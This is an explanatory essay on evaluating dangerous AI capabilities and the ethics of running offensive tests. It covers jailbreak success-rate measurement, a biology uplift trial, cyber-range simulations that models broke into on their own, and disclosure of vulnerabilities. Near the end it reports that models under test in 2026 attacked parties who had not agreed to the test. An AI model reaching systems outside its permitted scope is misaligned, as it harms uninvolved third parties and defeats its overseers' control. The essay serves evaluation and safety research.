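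Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They would halt development of high-risk systems when the justifications are inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little work and would show readers where a rule-out claim is weakest. Halting development is a much bigger step. They find it unclear how anyone could currently justify some of the assumptions for systems that act on their own, so their rule would probably stop work on high-risk systems of that kind whatever the tests found. That may be the right policy, but the case for it has to be based on how bad the risks are as well as how weak the tests are.

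### What an attack success rate measures

Developers often report red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a model to do something forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask what this rate measures. A poll of 1,000 voters estimates the views of a known electorate. An attack success rate similarly estimates the chance that an attack would succeed across some population of attacks, but testers often don't specify that population.

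To fix this, Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model that can be treated statistically. It specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how common each one is, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. Testers also have to say how they combine repeated attempts. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

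1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%. The number 392 is from a paper comparing two attack methods. The paper gave its own method 392 tries at each harmful request and counted the request as a success if the best response passed. For the rival method, it counted only a single final response. It reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that its own method was more effective, but the first rate estimates how often at least one of 392 tries succeeds, while the second estimates how often a single response does.

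Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repetition alone can produce a high success rate. They gave one of Meta's Llama 2 models 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge of success.

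The requests used in a test may not represent the harm it is meant to measure. Some of those 160 requests were for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, in the category of forbidden political activity, answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten. The success rate on such a list, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether a model is dangerous or safe.

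The judge, usually another AI model, makes mistakes too. If α is the true success rate, the rate that testers should expect to observe is:

observed rate = (sensitivity × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α))

Sensitivity is the judge's chance of recognising a real success, and the false-alarm rate is its chance of counting a harmless answer as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on their answers.

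For a null result, the judge's sensitivity matters most. If a judge misses half of real successes and raises no false alarms, a true success rate of 4% will appear as 2%, and a short test may well show no successes. Testers can check sensitivity by having experts grade a sample of the same answers. When Jin and colleagues did so, their automated judge's harm ratings averaged 18.4 points higher than those of three experts on a 100-point scale. They therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

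### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Jasper Götting and colleagues, who published it in 2025, reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar expert score, 21.1%, on the questions that don't require images. It also states that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

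A model that knows more than virologists about fixing failed experiments seems likely to help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers off.

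The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Instead of a dangerous virus, participants produced a harmless one that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

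The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models gave no visible help on this measure.

This null result doesn't exclude uplift, because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish. They calculate that, at the lower rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

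Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

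The interval can still support a rule-out claim if the claim covers only large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. For an evaluator who had set that limit, this trial would be good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a fivefold advantage on such tasks, but it would not be good evidence against a twofold advantage.

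The question set measures how well the models answer questions and the trial measures what beginners can do with their help, so the two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts wrote the questions in technical language, while beginners often don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

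The trial may also have underestimated the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could judge the models' answers.

The trial also can't show what later models would do. Its newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which reached participants in the last weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra more than a year later. A newer model that gave fewer wrong sequences could remove one of the participants' main obstacles. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately,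 so the trial doesn't show whether anyone could have completed the whole project alone.

### A simulated company network

In cybersecurity, evaluators can let a model try something much closer to the real attack, because they can build a network for it to break into. UK AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, is a company network with around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without login credentials and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

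The milestones let evaluators distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that barely started. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none completed the simulation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer Mythos checkpoint had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

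According to AISI, The Last Ones has nobody watching the network or responding to the attack, no defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

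These omissions weaken the evidence from a success much more than the evidence from a failure. A model that can't take over an undefended network is very unlikely to take over a similar defended one, so The Last Ones was a good proxy for ruling out autonomous attacks on defended companies, provided that the testers got the model's best performance. Once models began to pass, the test could no longer rule out such attacks, and AISI had to build a harder one.

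Zero Energy is a simulated company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) says that the company's network has stronger security controls and that its builders planted no route to a successful attack. The models ran with their cybersecurity safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

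Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The models found routes that the builders had neither planted nor foreseen. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no credentials. The builders were specialists who designed the network themselves with help from a security company, so they seem to have had the best possible chance of listing every route through it. Because they still missed some, there is strong reason to doubt such lists for real networks, which are larger and less tidy.

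Zero Energy is still easier to break into than a well-defended company in some respects. Its machines had automated protection, but it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the network used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders.

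Because the proxy task was hard, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support only the narrow claim that the model couldn't take over a hardened network with AISI's tools and budget. They reveal little about what it could do to a poorly defended network or how much it could help a skilled human. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure help to human attackers for any of the models.

### Whether uplift trials can inform a release

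Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually stops too early to support claims about harm. It ends when the model produces forbidden text, before anyone checks whether a person could use that text or could have found the same thing with a search engine. They would ask how much more harm people can do with a model, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous content.

The objection applies to null results too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners mostly needed help with ordinary laboratory skills, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive. A red-teamer looking for forbidden text would not record such help, even though it could determine whether a beginner succeeds. The objection applies less to tests on simulated networks, because AISI checks whether the model took over the network rather than what it wrote.

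To measure uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the people working with it contributed anything or just passed on its answers. Few existing studies come close to this. Their review lists nine evaluations of harmful tasks, several of which don't report how many people took part. In Anthropic's tests of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.5. OpenAI found an uplift of 1.15 with 100 participants, which was not statistically significant, and uplift was 0.94 in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks.

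These figures are hard to compare, partly because people mean different things by "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, and the British institute uses it for help to people who want to cause harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. The guidelines advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one specific combination of model, task and participants.

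The practical objection to Vaccaro and colleagues is that controlled trials are too slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that large studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, and that repeating them for every model could halt evaluation. They propose using past trials to work out how scores on quick tests relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the prediction crosses a set threshold.

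Clinics come to trust throat swabs in much the same way. But nine inconsistent studies are too few to establish how a model's test scores relate to the help it gives beginners. The virology scores of 2025 would have led most people to expect more help than beginners got. The relationship may also change, because a later model that explains things better to beginners could help them much more without scoring any higher on questions written by experts.

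Trials are too slow to run in the weeks before a release, but that doesn't excuse developers from running them at other times. They could run one on each major generation of models and use the results to judge the quick tests for the next. Until they do, a developer with three weeks to test a model can report which tasks it failed, but has to argue separately that people who want to cause harm would gain little from the model.

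## Deciding whether the test may be run: the ethics of offensive security and cyberweapons

To test the claim about amateurs and hospital networks, someone has to switch off a model's safeguards and let people use it to break into a hospital's network, real or simulated. If those people succeed, the testers will have a record of how they did it and a version of the model that would help anyone who stole it do the same. The testers have to decide beforehand whether what they could learn is worth that risk. Computer security professionals and philosophers who write about war have considered such decisions for decades.

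### Attacking in order to defend

The usual case for offensive security is that criminals will look for a system's flaws whether or not its owner does. An owner who pays someone to find them first may be able to repair them in time. Pierce, Jones and Warren accept this argument in *Penetration Testing Professional Ethics* (2006), but they want rules that distinguish testers from criminals, since both use the same techniques. A tester should get the client's written permission and test her attack tools in an isolated laboratory before using them on a live system. If she finds a flaw that endangers human life, she should report it at once, along with a way to fix it.

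One objection to offensive security testing is that anyone who has the skills and tools can use them to attack. Pierce and colleagues themselves worry that terrorists could enrol in university courses on security testing. Rules about a tester's conduct do little to stop a stranger who later gets hold of her tools. A test can also crash the system it was supposed to protect, and firms that sell tests profit from their clients' fear.

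A test can still raise ethical questions when the client has permitted it. Faily, McAlaney and Iacob interviewed eight professional testers for *Ethical Dilemmas and Dimensions in Penetration Testing*, which describes an investment bank that wants to know whether its staff obey a ban on unauthorised USB devices. The bank asks a security firm to adapt a known piece of malware so that, when an employee plugs in an infected USB stick, it emails spreadsheets to the firm. This may well be legal, but it tricks employees who haven't agreed to the test, and some of them may be breaking the rule only to get their work done. Some interviewees thought a company's security policy was enough to justify testing its staff, while others said that they or their firms avoided tests based on deception.

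Faily and colleagues object that Pierce and colleagues equate legal behavior with ethical behavior. This objection is mostly fair, although Pierce and colleagues do protect employees somewhat by having testers who trick them report the results only as summary statistics.

Bellaby (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Hacking Operations*, asks when people may hack without anyone's permission. He discusses political hackers such as the Anonymous collective and sets aside people who hack to test systems. He argues that hackers may act to defend themselves or others when the state has negligently failed to protect people's vital interests, which include privacy and liberty as well as physical safety. An occasional error by a sound institution doesn't qualify, and neither does disagreement with a decision the state reached properly.

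A researcher might use this argument to justify breaking into a developer's servers to test an unreleased model that she believes endangers the public. She would have to show that the state had been negligent, which is difficult in a country whose government already tests models. Believing that the government should test more would not meet Bellaby's standard, because that is only a disagreement about policy.

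### Who can consent to the risk

Medical researchers have long needed the consent of the people they experiment on. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the ethical principles of medical research to computer research. It kept three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing harms against benefits) and justice. It added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

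Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues mainly change who needs protection. The older rules protect "human subjects", the people a researcher deals with or collects private information about. Computer research can also harm people who are not subjects in this sense, such as patients whose medical devices run software that a researcher is attacking. Dittrich and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask whether the work could harm anyone, including people it doesn't study.

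Under these principles, consent is valid only if people receive an accurate description of the risks, understand it and agree freely. One member of a group can't consent for the others, and consent to one study doesn't cover another. A researcher studying a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control, can't ask the owners of several hundred thousand home machines for consent. In such cases an ethics board may waive consent, but only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, doesn't harm the owners' rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researcher must also inform people afterwards.

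An AI developer can consent to an attack on its own model, just as a hospital can consent to an attack on its own network, but it can't consent on behalf of everyone a test might harm. Those people might catch an engineered disease, or lose their savings when thieves steal an attack that testers developed and use it on a bank, and nobody can ask them all. Consent can be waived when the risk is minimal. This waiver covers most capability tests, because asking a model exam questions about virology puts almost nobody at risk. It doesn't cover a test that could produce a new biological threat or a powerful attack tool, since the risk would be far from minimal if the test succeeded and the result got out.

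For tests of that kind, the nearest substitute for public consent is a decision by a government that answers to the public. Governments already accept some risks on their citizens' behalf when they license laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens. This is a reason to involve bodies such as UK AISI in the riskiest tests, even when the developer has more expertise. The developer's own approval carries less weight because the developer profits from the release, while much of the risk falls on others. *The Menlo Report*'s principle of justice says that the burdens of research should fall on those most likely to benefit from it. The public also benefits if a test reveals a danger in time, so the arrangement isn't entirely unfair, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to judge that.

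Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues warn that ethics boards often lack the expertise to see that a computing project is risky, so they expect researchers to identify the risks themselves. But Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey acknowledge in a companion guide, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (2013), that competition to publish and win grants can conflict with ethical considerations. An evaluator with three weeks before a product release is under at least as much pressure to finish.

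### Harm that testers foresee but do not intend

A tester who removes a model's safeguards can foresee that someone might steal the modified model, though she doesn't want this to happen. Philosophers discuss such cases under the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. Under this doctrine, a person may do an otherwise permissible act that has a harmful side effect if they intend the good effect, don't use the harm as a means to it, and have a good enough reason to accept the harm. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people nearby will die, may meet these conditions, but one who bombs the same people to frighten their government into surrender does not, because he uses their deaths as a means to his goal.

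Capability testing can satisfy the doctrine. The tester wants the model to produce a working attack, but she doesn't want it to harm anyone, and she learns just as much if it doesn't.

Intentions are hard to check from outside, so Bellaby suggests inferring them from people's methods and targets, which should match the justification they give. If a tester says she wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit, she has no reason to aim the exploit at a real company. If she has her answer after one exploit but collects fifty more, she must have another purpose, which may be a respectable one, such as measuring how often the model succeeds.

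Lin, Allhoff and Rowe (2012), in *War 2.0*, doubt that states can use double effect to excuse cyberattacks that hit civilians. Computers can be very precise when people want them to be, so an attacker may have been able to avoid damage that he calls an unfortunate side effect. Similarly, testers can't excuse the extra risk of using a dangerous version as unavoidable if a harmless stand-in would have answered their question. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, beginners grew a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

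### Whether the rules of war fit cyberweapons

Just war theory is the most developed account of when people may accept serious harm for the sake of protection. Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, lists its usual conditions for going to war: just cause, last resort, likelihood of success, proportionality, proper authority and right intention. Once a war has begun, further rules apply, including one that forbids attacks on civilians.

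Dipert argues that these principles don't easily fit cyberattacks. The tradition treats aggression as armed invasion or physical destruction, but a cyberattack may stop a country's banks or communications from working without injuring anyone or breaking anything. He therefore wants to count damage to how systems function as a harm, even when the machines are physically intact.

Dipert also thinks that most writers on the morality of war have neglected how much evidence a country needs before it acts. A victim of a cyberattack often can't be sure who launched it. In earlier work on pre-emptive war, he suggested that a country needs to be roughly 90% sure of the threat and to expect heavy damage if it does nothing, and he thinks a similar calculation could apply to cyberattacks. On this view, people act rightly if they have strong evidence at the time, even if it later proves misleading. By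 the same reasoning, a tester who releases a powerful model into a badly built test environment acts wrongly even if nothing escapes.

James Cook of the US Air Force Academy disagreed with Dipert in a reply published the same year. Cook accepts that some cases of cyberwarfare are hard to classify, but points out that this has always been true of conventional war, and he sees mostly differences of degree between the two. A middle position is that just war theory is necessary but needs an ethics of information to supplement it.

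Cook is right that the old conditions are still useful. A general can compare the harm of disabling a bank's network with the harm of bombing a bridge, even though only the bombing causes physical destruction. But the comparison works only if he counts the loss of the network as a harm, which is Dipert's point, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

The computer scientist Neil Rowe has long argued against the idea that cyberweapons are relatively harmless. In *The Ethics of Cyberweapons in Warfare* (2009), he says they can do serious harm like any other weapon, partly because they are unreliable and can damage systems other than their targets. The best-known example is Stuxnet, self-spreading software aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, which researchers discovered in 2010. It did little damage outside Iran, but Lin and colleagues note that it spread far beyond its target, forced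 security companies around the world to update their products, and gave other attackers ideas that they soon used. In *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, Rowe puts the cost of Stuxnet's collateral damage at $2.9 million, which he compares to the cost of a human death. In *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons*, he argues that cyberattacks can spread so easily that they become almost as hard to control as biological weapons.

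Rowe's *Ethics of cyberwar attacks* points out that most of the damage from a cyberattack is hidden inside data, so attackers can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. They are then tempted to launch a massive attack to make sure of doing some damage. Evaluators who can't tell whether their test would detect a capability face a similar temptation to keep making the test more dangerous, by training the model on more hazardous material or giving it more realistic targets, in the hope that the model's failures will eventually be convincing evidence that it lacks the capability.

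Lin and colleagues say one moral advantage of cyberattacks is that attackers can sometimes make them reversible. An attacker could encrypt the enemy's data instead of destroying it, then hand over the key when the war ends. Testers can similarly limit lasting harm by attacking a simulated network that they can rebuild and deleting an unguarded model after the test. But they can't take back an attack method once someone has copied it.

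### Keeping vulnerabilities secret

A government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, which will probably fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy or attack. The United States makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. Officials from several agencies consider how many people use the software, how much damage the flaw could cause, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is for intelligence, policing or military operations.

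An enemy can get the vulnerabilities in a government's stockpile by stealing them as well as by finding them independently. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders disclose only about 5.7% of a stockpile's vulnerabilities in a year. This seems to support secrecy, because if other people rarely find the same flaws, telling the manufacturer protects few users and deprives the government of a useful tool. But one theft could expose all the flaws in a stockpile of 50 in a day, whereas only about three would become public in a typical year at Ablon and Bogart's rate.

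The US National Security Agency had an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and displayed a ransom demand. According to Bellaby, it infected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries. In England, it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run public hospitals.

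Critics blame the agency for keeping the flaw secret for years, while its defenders reply that the victims had two months to install Microsoft's fix. An earlier warning would have given hospitals longer to update their computers, although some would probably never have done so. The case is a good argument that anyone who keeps such flaws secret should assume they may leak and weigh that risk from the beginning. But it is a poor argument against ever keeping a flaw secret, because the government might have gained a lot of intelligence from this one, and outsiders can't judge how much.

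AI evaluators now face the same choice over flaws like those that GPT-6.2 Astra found in a popular mobile operating system. An evaluator has a scientific reason to keep such a flaw secret, because the next model can't have read about it in training, which makes it a good test. But while the flaw stays secret, every phone with that operating system remains vulnerable. Pierce and colleagues would have a tester warn her client immediately about a flaw that endangers lives, and here the people at risk are millions of phone users who have no contract with the evaluator. Evaluators also have a weaker case for secrecy than spies do, because they can create new tests by writing their own software and planting flaws in it. They should tell the manufacturer, even though they will lose a good test question.

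### Why export controls caught the defenders

Governments have also tried to control the trade in attack tools. Dipert thought a treaty banning cyberweapons was virtually impossible because cyberweapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no exotic components, and any computer could become one. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and related technology, agreed to a more modest measure. They would control exports related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a computer's defences and then take its data or change how its programs run. The controls covered the tools for creating and operating such software and the technical knowledge for developing it.

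Security researchers objected that this described much of their work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code to prove it is real, then sends the code and an explanation to the company that can fix it. Under the controls, she could have needed an export licence to warn a company abroad. The US government dropped its first plan for applying the controls after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them critical. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical information that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack.

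The exemption depends on what the sender is doing, because the same code can be used to report a flaw or to exploit it. This works for a researcher who tells a manufacturer about a flaw in its product. It is harder to apply to an AI evaluator who sends a colleague abroad a benchmark of dozens of working exploits. Her purpose is defensive, but she isn't reporting the flaws to anyone who can fix them, and the benchmark would be as useful to a thief as to her colleague. A rule based only on purpose would let her send it without precautions, while a rule based only on content would stop the researcher from warning the manufacturer. A sensible rule for test materials has to account for purpose, content, who will receive the materials, and how securely the recipient will keep them.

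### When the test materials are dangerous

A model without safeguards is the most obviously hazardous material a capability test requires. If the evaluators have also trained it to perform better at the dangerous task, anyone who steals it gets a more capable tool than the developer planned to release.

A benchmark of exploits can enable a great deal of damage even if it contains only flaws that manufacturers have already fixed, like the browser flaws in OpenAI's internal test of GPT-6.2 Astra. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. A transcript of a successful test can also be dangerous. It shows which attempts worked, so a reader may learn the attack more easily than the person who ran the test did.

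The test materials become more dangerous if the model can do the task, because the transcripts may then contain a complete method, whereas transcripts from a model that can't do it contain little that would help an attacker. Evaluators have to decide how carefully to protect the materials before they know the result, so they should plan for the model to succeed.

Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues note that attackers may exploit a newly published flaw before developers can fix it, so publication can help criminals more than users at first, even if it helps users more in the long run. Computer security researchers usually address this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and delays publication to allow time for a fix.

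In May 2026 researchers at the security firm Dreadnode published a paper on attacks they had run against Meta's Llama Scout. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that they used an AI agent to run 674 attacks in about three hours and that 85% succeeded. The paper included some of the model's harmful answers word for word, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its authors, said that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing and that the work was mainly meant to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. He also argued that the attack techniques were already public but had become easier to use at scale.

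His argument is partly convincing. Meta lets people download Llama Scout, so anyone who knows the techniques could have produced similar answers. Meta also can't fix copies already downloaded, so a delay would have achieved less than it does for ordinary software. But it would still have let Meta check its newer models and warn companies that use this one. Help Net Security notes that Dheekonda had not tested whether later versions resisted the same attacks.

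Printing the answers is harder to defend than publishing the success rate, because a reader can learn that 85% of attacks succeeded without seeing a recipe. The best reason to print the answers is that readers could then check whether they were harmful. This matters here because the researchers used the same AI model to carry out the attacks and to judge the results, and Chouldechova and colleagues showed that such judges make mistakes. But the researchers could have given the full text to a few independent experts and published only their verdict. That would have been a better check, because most readers know little about malware or chemistry.

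### When a dangerous test cannot support its conclusion

Whether a test is ethical depends partly on what it can show. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits to society, and the main benefit of a test is what people learn from it. If a test is too weak to support the developer's intended conclusion, its benefit shrinks while its risk stays the same. Just war theory similarly requires that a war have some likelihood of success, so a country that can't achieve its aim by fighting has no right to kill people in the attempt, however good the aim is.

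To show that its model can't design a dangerous virus, a developer might remove the safeguards and train the model on hazardous research to get its best performance. If the test it then runs would detect the ability in only three out of ten models that have it, the developer learns little when its model fails. The developer also has to guard a version of the model with extra training in virology. A test that detected the ability in nine out of ten such models might create the same hazard but would be much easier to justify.

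The more dangerous test is still sometimes the better choice, because many of the steps that make a test more dangerous also make it more informative. Only the riskier trials, run without biological safeguards, showed SecureBio what GPT-6.2 Astra could do. The worst choice is often a compromise that creates dangerous materials but doesn't test the model convincingly, for instance because the evaluators use up their time removing the safeguards and have none left to find out what the model can do without them.

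Exaggerating what a test shows is itself unethical. Pierce and colleagues object when testers present a test that found nothing as assurance that the system has no vulnerabilities. They also consider public hacking contests unethical because they imply that a system that survives is secure, which a contest can't guarantee. This seems too strict for contests like Gray Swan's, which measure how often attacks succeed. But the criticism would be fair if a developer advertised its model as safe because nobody in a contest had broken it.

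A test is also hard to justify if nobody will act on the result. Faily and colleagues point out that some clients may want a penetration test only to obtain an accreditation and may then fix few of the problems it reveals. A developer that has already decided to release its model and only wants a favourable report is in the same position. The test puts other people at risk without benefiting them, because the model will be released whatever the test finds.

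A weak test can still be worth running because it sometimes detects a dangerous capability. A test that detects a capability three times out of ten will usually miss it, but each detection gives the developer a warning it would otherwise have missed. UK AISI learned that two models could take over Zero Energy, and it would have been right to run that test even if a model's failure on it meant very little. This reasoning justifies a lot of exploratory red-teaming, but it treats the test as a search. A developer who justified the risk by what the test might find can't present the result as proof that the model is safe if the test finds nothing.

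A different reply is that refusing to test can also harm people. If a developer releases a dangerous model without testing it, the first people to discover what it can do may be criminals. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues make a similar point about research on live malware. Even with several layers of protection, the malware might infect other people's computers, but those computers already face such infections every day, and the research may help prevent many more. They warn that trying to avoid all risk can discourage valuable research.

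The strength of this reply depends on what happens if nobody runs the test. The case for testing is very strong when a model is already public and people can remove its safeguards themselves, because testing an unguarded copy adds little danger and skipping the test leaves everyone unprepared. The case is weaker when the model is still on the developer's servers, because the developer can delay the release or limit who may use the model instead of running a dangerous test or releasing the model untested. Delay also has a downside, since the same model might help security teams find flaws or doctors treat patients, but the developer should weigh those lost benefits openly instead of treating the release date as fixed.

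Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by running the safe tests first, as the condition of last resort suggests. The easy proxy tasks that are best for ruling out a capability are usually among the least dangerous to run. If a model can't follow an ordinary laboratory protocol after a serious attempt to elicit its best performance, evaluators have little to gain from training it on hazardous virology. The dangerous test becomes easier to justify when a model passes the easy ones, because evaluators then have reason to fear the capability and no safer way to check for it.

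## Authorising and containing the test

Evaluators who decide to run a dangerous test must keep it from affecting anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Penetration tests do this largely through written approval and a list of permitted network addresses, because human testers can follow the list. But an AI agent may work unsupervised for more than a day and may treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that models under test had attacked people or organisations that hadn't agreed to take part.

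### Scope and permission

Suppose a developer tests whether its new agent can take over a simulated hospital network. The target is simulated, but the agent may run on a cloud company's machines and download tools from a public software library, and the owners of those systems haven't agreed to the test. Before the run, the evaluators should list every system the agent could reach, including those it could reach only if a barrier failed. For each one, they need either the owner's permission or a way to block the agent's access. They can't get permission from the owner of every system on the internet, so they can't fully authorise a test with open internet access.

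The written scope should also name the exact version of the model, the safeguards that are off, the permitted targets and actions, and the person who can stop the run. The agent's instructions should match this scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to put the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as orders. An order such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. A model told "You do not have internet access" may treat any real website it finds through that connection as part of the simulation.

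### Who may lawfully test whose model

In the United States and Britain, breaking into someone else's computer without permission is generally a crime, even for a well-meaning tester. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The Court held that he hadn't broken this law, because exceeding authorised access means entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user, and he had only misused a part that was open to him. It didn't decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether that takes a technical barrier.

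Some cases in AI testing are therefore easy. A developer may attack its own model, and a firm it hires may do so within the terms of the contract. A researcher who downloads an open model such as Llama Scout and attacks it on her own machine isn't entering anyone else's computer, though the model's licence may restrict her. A thief who breaks into a developer's servers to copy a model commits a crime. The difficult case is a researcher with an ordinary account who tries to jailbreak a model through its public website. She has permission to send prompts, but the terms of service may forbid the ones she wants to send. A prosecution looks unlikely to succeed after *Van Buren*, but she can't be certain, and the developer can still close her account or sue her for breach of contract.

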